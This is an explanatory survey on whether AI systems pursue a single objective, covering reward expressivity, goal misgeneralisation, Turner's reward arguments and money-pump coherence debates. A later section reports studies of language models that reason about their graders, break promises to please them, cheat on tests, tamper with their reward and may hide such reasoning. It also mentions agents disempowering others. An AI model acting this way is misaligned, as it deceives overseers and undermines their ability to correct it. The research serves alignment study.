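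Mathematical work on the reward hypothesis mostly concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to perform a task. Alice can define the task by listing acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking sequences of situations and actions. Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where Bob's situation is just his position.

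A smaller case shows why. Bob visits two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and Alice wants him to press a different colour in each room, so red then blue and blue then red are both acceptable. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, the two buttons must be equally good within each room. Pressing red in both rooms is then also optimal, although Alice wants to prevent it.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tried. They used small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. The proportion of sets with no Markov reward grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. Even if some reward expresses a task in each of several environments, there may be no single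 reward that works in all of them.

Alice's task still has a utility function, because a function over whole histories can give 1 when Bob presses different colours and 0 when he doesn't. If Bob's situation includes a record of the first button he pressed, even a Markov reward can express the task.

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, a utility function over histories exists, and a designer can turn it into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility after each step. Working out that change may require a memory of everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which lets the utility function take the form

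*u*(*t* · *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) · *u*(*h*)

where *t* · *h* is a step *t* followed by the history *h*, *r*(*t*) is the reward for that step, and γ(*t*), a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on everything afterwards. The axiom is easiest to understand when γ is 1. Suppose two histories are equally likely and one is much better than the other. An agent that satisfies the axiom does not care which of them begins with an extra step. Alice's two-button task violates the axiom, because whether red is the right button in the second room depends on what Bob did in the first.

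The reward hypothesis therefore holds for some goals and fails for others. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that anyone who accepts it has to reject goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts.

Bowling and colleagues show that some quite ordinary goals fail because limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. It prefers a plan with 50 trips and 10 units to one with 80 trips and 12 units, because the second breaks the limit. Now suppose that under either plan, the taxis will instead follow a light schedule of 20 trips and 8 units on a random half of days. The first plan now averages 35 trips and 9 units, and the second averages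 50 trips and 10 units. The firm now prefers the second plan, although the same light schedule was added to both.

Vector rewards can express more than scalar rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that for any set of deterministic policies, including Alice's, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that picks it out. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressiveness requires violating at least one axiom. The taxi firm has a good reason for its limit, so the violation may not matter much in its case.

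### Should an AI have a single function?

Even when several aims can be written as one function, it can be a bad idea to build that function into a machine. Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He draws on population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

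The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six implications that are hard to accept. Ranking by total wellbeing leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, on which any population of very happy people is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Ranking by average wellbeing implies that it can be better to add a few tortured people to a very happy population than to add many people who are almost as happy. Arrhenius showed that a ranking that avoided all six implications would contain a cycle, because it would have to put each population in a series above the one before and also put the first above the last.

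Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain. One option is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle must be left undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. Another option is to give each comparison a probability. Any consistent ranking must contradict at least one comparison in the cycle, so the probabilities that the individual comparisons fail must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of four comparisons, at least one must have a 25% or greater chance of failing. He adds that learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem if the system still learns a complete ranking.

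Arrhenius's theorem is consistent with an AI having a complete ranking of populations. A designer could accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as some philosophers do, and tell the system to maximise total wellbeing. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about the ethics. This is a moral objection to using the function, not a reason to doubt that it exists, and it has force mainly for systems whose decisions affect who lives.

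A system that is uncertain about its objectives can still maximise a single function. If it is 70% confident in one utility function and 30% confident in another, it can put them on a common scale and maximise their weighted average, which is itself a utility function. To avoid this, it also needs a different decision rule. Eckersley suggests, for example, that it could act only when the best option leads by a clear margin and otherwise ask for supervision. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives.

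Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise a broader idea, that aligning an AI means getting it to satisfy human preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Someone who wants to be both honest and helpful has to work out what each requires in a particular case, and how to weigh them, before she has a preference. A utility function can record the result but not the reasons, and it is hard to predict what she would endorse in a new situation without knowing those reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. They grant that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact, and think that any practical alternative should be compact too.

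They also show that a system whose aims depend on context may still have one function. Suppose an assistant's reward depends on the user's current instruction, and it maximises its total reward over all instructions. A single utility function covers the whole sequence, even though the task changes with every instruction. If easy requests earn 10 points and hard ones earn 2, the assistant has a reason to steer the user towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant should rank histories only against others with the same sequence of instructions, and treat histories with different sequences as incomparable. It would then try to do each task well, with no reliable tendency to influence which task came next. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer such preferences at scale.

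### Objectives with a target

Many aims have a right amount. A homeostatic objective has a target level, and too much is as bad as too little. Vamplew and colleagues mention salt, which animals regulate using several biological signals, including taste and the concentration of the blood. They treat this as evidence against a single objective, but several homeostatic objectives fit easily into one function:

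*U* = −Σ (*x* − target)²

where the sum runs over the regulated quantities and *x* is the current level of each. The highest possible value is 0, when everything is on target.

Suppose a greenhouse controller has targets of 20 °C and 60% humidity, and the current readings are 16 °C and 56%. Both are 4 below target, so *U* is −(4² + 4²) = −32. The controller can make four corrections of one unit each. If it uses all four on temperature, *U* rises to −16, but if it uses two on each quantity, *U* rises to −8. The first unit of correction to a reading raises *U* by 7 and the last by only 1, so the controller works on whichever reading is furthest from its target. It stops when both are on target. A controller that maximised temperature plus humidity would get the same total however it divided its corrections, and it would carry on past 20 °C for as long as it could.

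The formula sets how much weight each aim gets relative to the others, even if nobody chose those weights. For example, measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would multiply each temperature error by 1.8 and its square by 3.24, so the controller would give temperature more than three times as much weight.

A target does not guarantee restraint, even in a system that really maximises the formula (and whether language models keep to such targets is a matter for experiments). When the level of a quantity is uncertain, its expected contribution to *U* is

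−(mean − target)² − variance

so a controller that is already on target on average can still gain by making the temperature steadier. A perfect maximiser would keep looking for ways to do so, however small the gain. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips, which might never be sure that it had counted correctly. Eckersley thinks that this failure is probably easy to avoid, either by rounding the AI's estimate of its chance of success or by charging it a small cost for further actions and resources. The small cost may not be enough if the AI can cheaply build a second system that does not pay it. The designer would have to make the first system pay for whatever the second one does.

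## Does a system trained on one objective come to pursue it?

The designer of a route planner can write the function it should optimise into the code that compares routes. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes the function into the training program instead, and the trained system may pursue that function, a different one, or none.

### What a reward does

Suppose a warehouse robot can lift a parcel with one gripper or two. If it uses two, it delivers the parcel and the training program gives a reward of 1. If it uses one, it drops the parcel and the reward is 0. The robot's policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and the robot uses two grippers with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)). At the start θ is 0, so the robot uses two grippers half the time.

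Training repeats three steps. The robot acts, the program gives a reward, and the learning algorithm changes θ by

Δθ = α · *r* · ∂ log π(*a*)/∂θ

where *r* is the reward, α sets how large the changes are, and π(*a*) is the probability that the policy gave to the robot's latest action. The last factor is positive if raising θ makes that action more likely, and negative if it makes it less likely. With α at 1, the first successful lift raises θ by 0.5, and the robot then uses two grippers 62% of the time. A second success raises that to 71%.

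This is the simplest policy-gradient method, and engineers use more elaborate versions of it to train networks with billions of parameters. The three steps don't require the system to represent the reward, let alone want it. The robot ends up with a higher θ and a habit of using two grippers, which it would keep if someone switched off the rewards after training. If someone began to reward one-gripper lifts, it would not respond until the algorithm had changed θ again. The steps don't, however, rule out a network that does represent the reward.

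### Learning the wrong thing

Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that once training ends, a system's actions no longer depend on the base objective. Its actions depend on whatever algorithm training left behind, which need not contain an objective. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but it did not make people care how common their genes become, and someone who decides not to have children may be pursuing her own aims competently. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect this analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. They used it mainly to show that an optimisation process can produce an optimiser with different aims.

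A system can do what its designers want throughout training, then keep its skills in a new setting but use them for something else. Lauro Langosco and colleagues documented such a case in 2022, with an agent that played the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) recounts that when the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes their definition, in which the agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". "Out-of-distribution" means in situations unlike those in training.

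The agent was rewarded for collecting the coin, as the designers intended, but it learned something else that had always earned the same reward. It may have had an internal target such as "reach the end", or just a well-practised habit of running right and jumping over obstacles, so "pursues the wrong goal" is an as-if description here. Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking* describes a model that learned from multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and came to choose answers by position.

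A trainer can reduce the problem by finding situations where the two aims lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports some success with training on situations where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that always runs right has high regret on levels with the coin somewhere else, so the method would favour those levels. Choosing levels only because the agent scores badly can fail, since some levels don't allow any agent to score well. Any such training depends on someone being able to produce the revealing situations before the system encounters them in use.

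### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, drew a more general conclusion in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He first claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) will not come to value reward as their main aim. He calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably chooses to skip the task and get the reward rather than do the task and get no reward.

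Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button exists, training will not have inclined it to seize the button. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that cares about clearing rubbish and understands its own training can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

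Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that seek reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce people who maximise it. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching something red in Hubinger and colleagues' maze.

Theorems that some learning algorithms converge on the reward-maximising policy don't support the objection either. They assume, roughly, that the agent explores so thoroughly that high rewards anywhere eventually influence its choices everywhere, and real agents don't explore that much. Turner says that if the theorems applied to a person, she would cross the world to take a very rewarding drug she had never tried.

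He confined the argument mainly to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. He also exempted AIXI, because Hutter defined it as a maximiser of reward.

Turner's second claim is that a reward function is a different kind of object from a utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes, while the learning algorithm uses rewards to change the system. Suppose we add 10 to both of the gripper robot's rewards, making them 11 and 10. The new numbers express the same preference as 1 and 0 if we treat them as utilities, but they can have quite different effects as rewards. If the robot tries one gripper first, a reward of 0 leaves θ unchanged, but a reward of 10 lowers it by 5, and the robot will then use two grippers less than 1% of the time. The average change over both possible first actions is the same in each case,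 and engineers usually subtract a typical reward to avoid such jumps.

Reading an agent's preferences directly off its reward function is a category mistake, because the reward function is code in the training set-up, not part of the agent. Bowling and colleagues' method for turning a utility function into a reward does not remove the mistake. A designer who uses it has encoded her own preferences, and she still has to find out what the machine learned from them.

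The argument still allows "this agent seeks reward" to be an ordinary factual claim, which could be true of one agent and false of another. Defenders of Hubinger and colleagues' term "base objective" can also reply that it only ever meant the criterion the learning algorithm uses. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system with its own aims that behaves well in training because it understands how training would otherwise change it. Their account already assumes that training adjusts the system without giving it a goal, so the dispute with them is largely about terminology.

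A better objection concerns systems that keep learning while they act. These systems must weigh what already works against trying something new, and it is hard to explain how they do so without a running estimate of future reward. The same difficulty arises with people. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asks what, if anything, a reward function corresponds to in us, and treats providing update signals as only one of the requirements an answer must meet. Even so, an estimate of future reward can guide an agent's learning without being what the agent cares about.

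### Learned values and contextual aims

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that, for most goals in a complex world, a designer probably can't avoid the uncertainty by writing the utility function into the agent by hand and letting it plan. If a paperclip maximiser's function scores what its cameras show, the agent loses points whenever it looks away from its paperclips, even to make more. If the function scores the agent's internal picture of the world, the designer has to know in advance how that picture will represent a paperclip, and the function may stop working when the agent learns a better representation. Chess avoids both problems because the rules define the board and what counts as a win. But strong chess programs still use a learned estimate of how good a position is, because they can't search every game to its end.

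The agent has to learn a model of value from examples, and that model will have errors. Planning makes those errors worse. Suppose three ordinary plans are each worth 10, and the agent estimates them at 9, 10 and 11. A strange plan, unlike anything in its training, is worth 2, but the agent estimates it at 15. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will choose the strange one. Searching harder makes it more likely to find such a plan.

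Millidge expects this to produce incoherent behaviour, with plans that fit noise in the value model, and he thinks it limits how much damage a powerful planner could do. A commenter replied that an agent can pursue a broken function coherently, so it might steadily pursue a bizarre goal. Which of these happens depends on the shape of the errors, and neither argument settles what that shape will be. Millidge's point also counts more against the assumption that people write the function than against the assumption that it is fixed, because a learned value model can be just as fixed as a handwritten one if engineers stop training the agent before they release it.

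Proponents of contextual aims also reject the fixed function. Turner and others developed a version called shard theory, in which training builds many separate influences on behaviour, each active in situations like those that produced it. If the warehouse robot was rewarded for care among the glassware and for speed in the loading bay, it may have learned to be careful in one place and quick in the other. Its training does not determine what it will do when someone leaves a crate of glasses in the loading bay.

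Another argument for expecting contextual aims counts the possible functions, but it assumes that training picks among them at random, which it does not. With three outcomes, each scored high or low, there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. If the scores can differ between four contexts, there are 2¹² = 4,096, and only 8 of those are the same in every context. An agent drawn at random would therefore almost certainly have contextual aims. But a similar count would show that almost no function gives the same label to two slightly different photographs of a cat, and networks routinely learn functions that do.

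The mechanism is a better reason to take contextual aims seriously, and it also suggests when they should weaken. Training reinforces a habit only on the tasks it helps with, so a habit that helps with every task is reinforced all the time. Turner himself noted that, for this reason, a broad enough mixture of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward. It would also strengthen "do what the user asked", so breadth favours general aims over narrow ones without favouring reward in particular.

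### How training could produce a reward-seeker

Developers train current language models in several stages. A model first learns to predict text, and usually then to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards based on human judgements or on automatic checks such as running the model's code, and developers may add further training for safety. Each stage has its own objective and starts from the parameters that the last one left. Even within the reinforcement-learning stage, the usual objective is not reward alone. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives it as

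expected reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the model from before this stage, KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from it, and β sets the penalty for moving.

Suppose the earlier model answers correctly 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. The best possible policy under this formula gives the correct answer only 40% of the time if β is 1, and 93% of the time if β is 0.25. A model that learned this objective perfectly would still not choose the highest-reward answer every time.

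Training in stages also weakens one of Turner's arguments, as he acknowledges in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He had assumed that a system would not think about reward early in training, so the algorithm would have no such thoughts to strengthen. But a language model has read about rewards, graders and AI systems that chase high scores before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

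His critics have a more basic reply, which is that a simple learning algorithm can produce a system that itself learns. In the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, one contributor describes a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A basic network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training changes it. A network that has a memory, sees its past rewards and has trained on many such swaps will change levers after a few failures, even though its parameters stay the same.

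Suppose one lever pays 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two may swap. Each failure on the lever that was better is four times as likely if they have swapped. To maximise reward, an agent that starts out thinking a swap 1% likely should change levers after four failures in a row, when the odds of a swap have gone from 1:99 to 256:99. A network trained by a plain policy-gradient method can learn to behave in roughly this way. An algorithm that does not plan for reward can therefore produce a network that does. It is less clear how much this tells us about language models, which do not normally see their rewards and would have to infer what earns them.

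Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains why training might produce a system that pursues reward. Wanting a high score is a simple aim that applies in every task and needs no further purpose behind it. But the essay treats seeking reward for its own sake as one of several possibilities. A system might care about something else and seek reward as a means to it, or it might have a mix of ordinary motives that together score just as well. All of these could earn the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one emerges.

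Even a system that seeks reward could be maximising one of several quantities. One is the total reward for a whole episode of training. Another is the return that the algorithm uses to reinforce each action, which often discounts later rewards. If a system can take 5 points now or 6 at the next step, and the discount is 20% per step, a system maximising the total waits for the 6, while one maximising the discounted return takes the 5 because the 6 counts as only 4.8. With a single reward at the end of each episode, as is standard for language models, the two systems behave identically in training, so saying that a system pursues its reward doesn't identify a single function.

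### Evidence from language models

The best evidence that training can produce reward-seeking comes from OpenAI's o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied copies of the model saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of written reasoning in which the model recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. Reasoning about grading and oversight in general also became more common in capability tests. In at least one test environment, it became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase there.

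A model can reason about its grader without acting for its approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader change what it does. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish a coding task. For a late o3 checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

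Setting the grader against another authority matters because in early trials the models tended to infer one authority's wishes from another's. A model that learned only what the grader liked might have assumed that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

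In these checkpoints, reinforcement learning seems to have increased the influence of what the model believed about its grader. The result comes from coding tasks and a model without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can depend on context. Their measure also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose. They also cite evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. That supports a claim about how the behaviour is produced, but a representation of a grader is much less than a utility function that ranks all outcomes.

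Other results suggest that models do not automatically learn to seek reward. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits. It is also unclear whether learning to cheat reliably leads to broader misbehaviour. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage and other misconduct, but *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a 2026 reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute found this only inconsistently.

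Turner argues that most "reward hacking" is not reward optimisation, because a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way to do the task without tampering with the reward itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on his essay agrees that o3 would probably not short-circuit its reward, but thinks that in some coding work it aims at "solving the task" in a sense closer to what the grader checks than to what people meant. That reading fits Højmark and colleagues' results quite well, and such behaviour would worry developers even if Turner is right about reward optimisation.

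Later training may change a model's motives or merely hide them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that between the late o3 checkpoint and the released model, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test about falsifying logs, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task. They could not yet tell whether the first drop occurred because the model's motives had improved or because it had stopped writing such reasoning down. Redwood Research suggests a more direct test, in which developers honestly offer a model control of its own reward inside an isolated container and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. But even a model that pursues only reward would have a reason to decline if it suspected that the developers would interrupt and penalise it.

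## Must a highly capable system act as if it had one fixed goal?

Some researchers expect a sufficiently capable system to behave as if it had a single goal, even if training leaves it with a jumble of habits and motives. They argue that a system without a single goal will keep losing things it values, and that capable systems don't keep making losses they could avoid. This is the strongest case for the single-objective model because it assumes very little about how engineers trained the system or what is inside it.

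### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with C and pays £1 to swap C for B, £1 to swap B for A, and £1 to swap A for C. It now has C again, is £3 poorer, and would make the same swaps again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

No utility function fits these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro claimed in 2007 and 2008 that any system either acts as if it maximises expected utility or has "vulnerabilities" through which it loses resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, developed the argument. Developers have a reason to remove such losses, and so does a system that can modify itself. On this argument, the system will behave like an expected-utility maximiser once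 the losses are gone.

An agent with circular preferences can lose resources even if nobody exploits it. A warehouse robot that prefers having a crate on shelf A to shelf B, B to C, and C to A can drain its battery by carrying the crate round in circles. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the coherence argument as showing a pressure towards goal-directedness, but allows that a particular agent may never face the situations in which it would lose.

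### What the theorems establish

Writers who make this argument often appeal to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or else risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems usually cited and argues that none of them shows this.

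Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve losses. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do involve losses, but they concern beliefs. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so she spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains. She should change her probabilities, but the argument doesn't limit what she may want.

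The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns policies for choosing actions based on observations. Such a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a non-zero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid losses.

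Rohin Shah, who had himself criticised coherence arguments, replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it will move from 3 back to 1 only if someone pays it, since otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. Shah acknowledged that giving every move a price already assumes completeness.

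Shah also agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd, since people who describe a theorem in plain English rarely list every condition. Several other readers objected to the title for similar reasons. This part of the dispute is mostly about wording. The substantive question is whether an agent with incomplete preferences must lose anything.

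### An agent that cannot rank its options

Thornley imagines an agent that, like the person torn between two countries, has incomplete preferences. It can't rank a Fabergé egg (A) against its long-lost wedding album (B). It prefers A to A−, the same egg with a small scratch, but it can't rank A− against B either. It might therefore swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with a scratched egg when it could have kept the unscratched one.

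The agent with circular preferences wanted each swap it made, but the agent with incomplete preferences could have refused either swap without acting against its preferences. It can avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one it has already given up. After giving up the perfect egg for the album, it refuses to swap the album for the scratched egg. Its preferences are still incomplete, so it could take either if offered a fresh choice between an egg and an album.

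Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which swaps are coming and it can plan ahead. Suppose it has given up A and can now get only B or C. The rule would cause trouble if B were worse than A and C were worse than B, because the agent would have to refuse B and take C. But by transitivity C would then also be worse than A, so an agent that planned ahead would have kept A. If the agent didn't know what was coming, its loss is due to ignorance, not necessarily to a flaw in its preferences.

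In a 2022 book on money pumps, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a principle that implies following such a rule is irrational. He holds that only the options an agent can still reach affect whether its choice is rational. The perfect egg is out of reach by the second swap, so taking the scratched one then can't be irrational, and the mistake must have been to give up the perfect egg. He concludes that rationality requires keeping the perfect egg in such cases, and he uses this requirement to build a money pump that forces an agent with incomplete preferences to lose. As Thornley replies, Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires. To predict an AI's behaviour, we would need to know that advanced systems will in fact ignore options they have already turned down, and a system that follows the rule does not ignore them.

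This reply seems correct, although one commenter noted that the rule requires the agent to remember what it has refused, and that the agent might have better uses for that memory. The reply also bears on the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Would such an agent complete its own preferences?

John Wentworth once thought that a committee whose members can veto trades is safe from exploitation without being a utility maximiser. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded him otherwise, and Wentworth and David Lorell set out the new argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

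In their example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. Occasionally someone offers to replace their pizza with a random one, and either of them can veto the swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either, because John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni.

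John and David can do better by signing a contract in which John promises not to veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, which from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If one swap comes up more often than the other, the contract could favour John or David, so they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect. They set the odds to keep their chance of ending up with anchovy the same as before, so the contract only converts some of their chance of mushroom into a chance of pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to complete them.

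Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the problem. A pair that looked ahead could accept anchovy in place of mushroom, knowing that pepperoni would come next. He proposes that such agents reject any sequence of trades if at least one member prefers another available sequence and the others find it at least as good, and choose freely among the rest. John and David would then gain nothing from the contract. If they can't look ahead, they won't know that they are missing a better outcome, so they will feel no pressure to change.

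Wentworth and Lorell had partly anticipated this. They suggested that if an agent can't look ahead, a designer who can, or training itself, might complete its preferences. Thornley grants that this could happen, but it only helps if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent that picks A will miss a better version of A, and a 50% chance that an agent that picks B will miss a better version of B. If the agent picks A with probability *p*, it misses out with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so committing it to A or to B would not reduce the risk.

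He also concedes that an agent usually has a reason to keep its preferences but no such reason to keep the gaps in them. If it lost a preference, it would make choices that it now regards as worse. If it had a gap between eggs and albums and came to prefer eggs, it would choose eggs, which it does not now regard as worse. Incomplete preferences may therefore survive the money pump and still disappear for some other reason.

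Another objection is that the rules gradually complete the agent's preferences, since each arbitrary choice limits the choices that follow. Sami Petersen addresses this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He proves that an agent can avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty, by choosing any currently acceptable plan that no plan available earlier beats. He also shows that, for agents that don't know what choices are coming, some gaps in their preferences always remain, however many choices they face.

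When the agent does know, his argument is less formal. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water may set off towards the hay. From then on, anyone can predict that it will eat, but this does not show that it preferred hay. A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answered that the mule has completed its preferences at the start. Both descriptions fit what the mule does on one occasion. On another day it might walk to the water, so it could act as if it had one goal each time, even though that goal might differ from day to day.

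### Do capable systems remove their losses?

Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the argument at several points. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict AI behaviour, though he doesn't defend this. His objection to the mathematics concerns continuity. The driver who gave safety strict priority over speed violates that axiom, and she might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest chance of disaster. That may be strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys her a little safety.

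He also doubts that AI systems will avoid every guaranteed loss. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The preferences of successive elected governments can form the same cycle. Boards and democracies have survived anyway, presumably because the losses are small or the benefits of majority voting outweigh them.

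An agent with inconsistent preferences loses money to a money pump only if someone runs one. Real exploitation tends to rely on lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of those. A company might therefore get more for its money by teaching its AI to recognise fraud than by removing the last inconsistencies from the AI's preferences. Full consistency may also require an impractical amount of computing if the system represents the world in detail.

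Bales notes a further problem for the idea that a system will repair itself. Suppose an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A builds a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor would pay to get A rather than C, even though A is worse than C by the original agent's preferences.

These arguments do not rule out a weaker conclusion, which Bales accepts. Pressure to be competent should push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, particularly in situations that come up often or where somebody is likely to exploit them. For example, a trading program that loses £3 in every cycle, thousands of times a day, will not stay in use for long, but an assistant with circular preferences about poetry might never lose anything as a result.

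Even if the money-pump argument succeeded completely, we would learn little about an agent's behaviour from it unless we knew what the agent's preferences were about, since some utility function fits even a brick. Thornley mentions an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The money pump doesn't show whether the agent cares only about flavours, in which case it is wasting money and has a reason to stop, or about the sequence of trades, in which case it may be getting exactly what it wants.

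### Messy minds and fixed goals

Soares expects the first minds people build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate goal that the rest of the system serves. He is sometimes misread as saying that any practical AI will have a tidy internal structure with a single objective in it. He expects the behaviour of these early minds to depend on how they happen to resolve their internal tensions as they reflect on themselves. By the time such a system has become a full superintelligence, he thinks, it will have resolved many of these tensions and will at least behave as if it had a particular goal. Even while an AI is still a mess inside, he expects that it will usually be reasonable to describe it as pursuing some objective, insofar as it can find actions that force the future into a narrow band.

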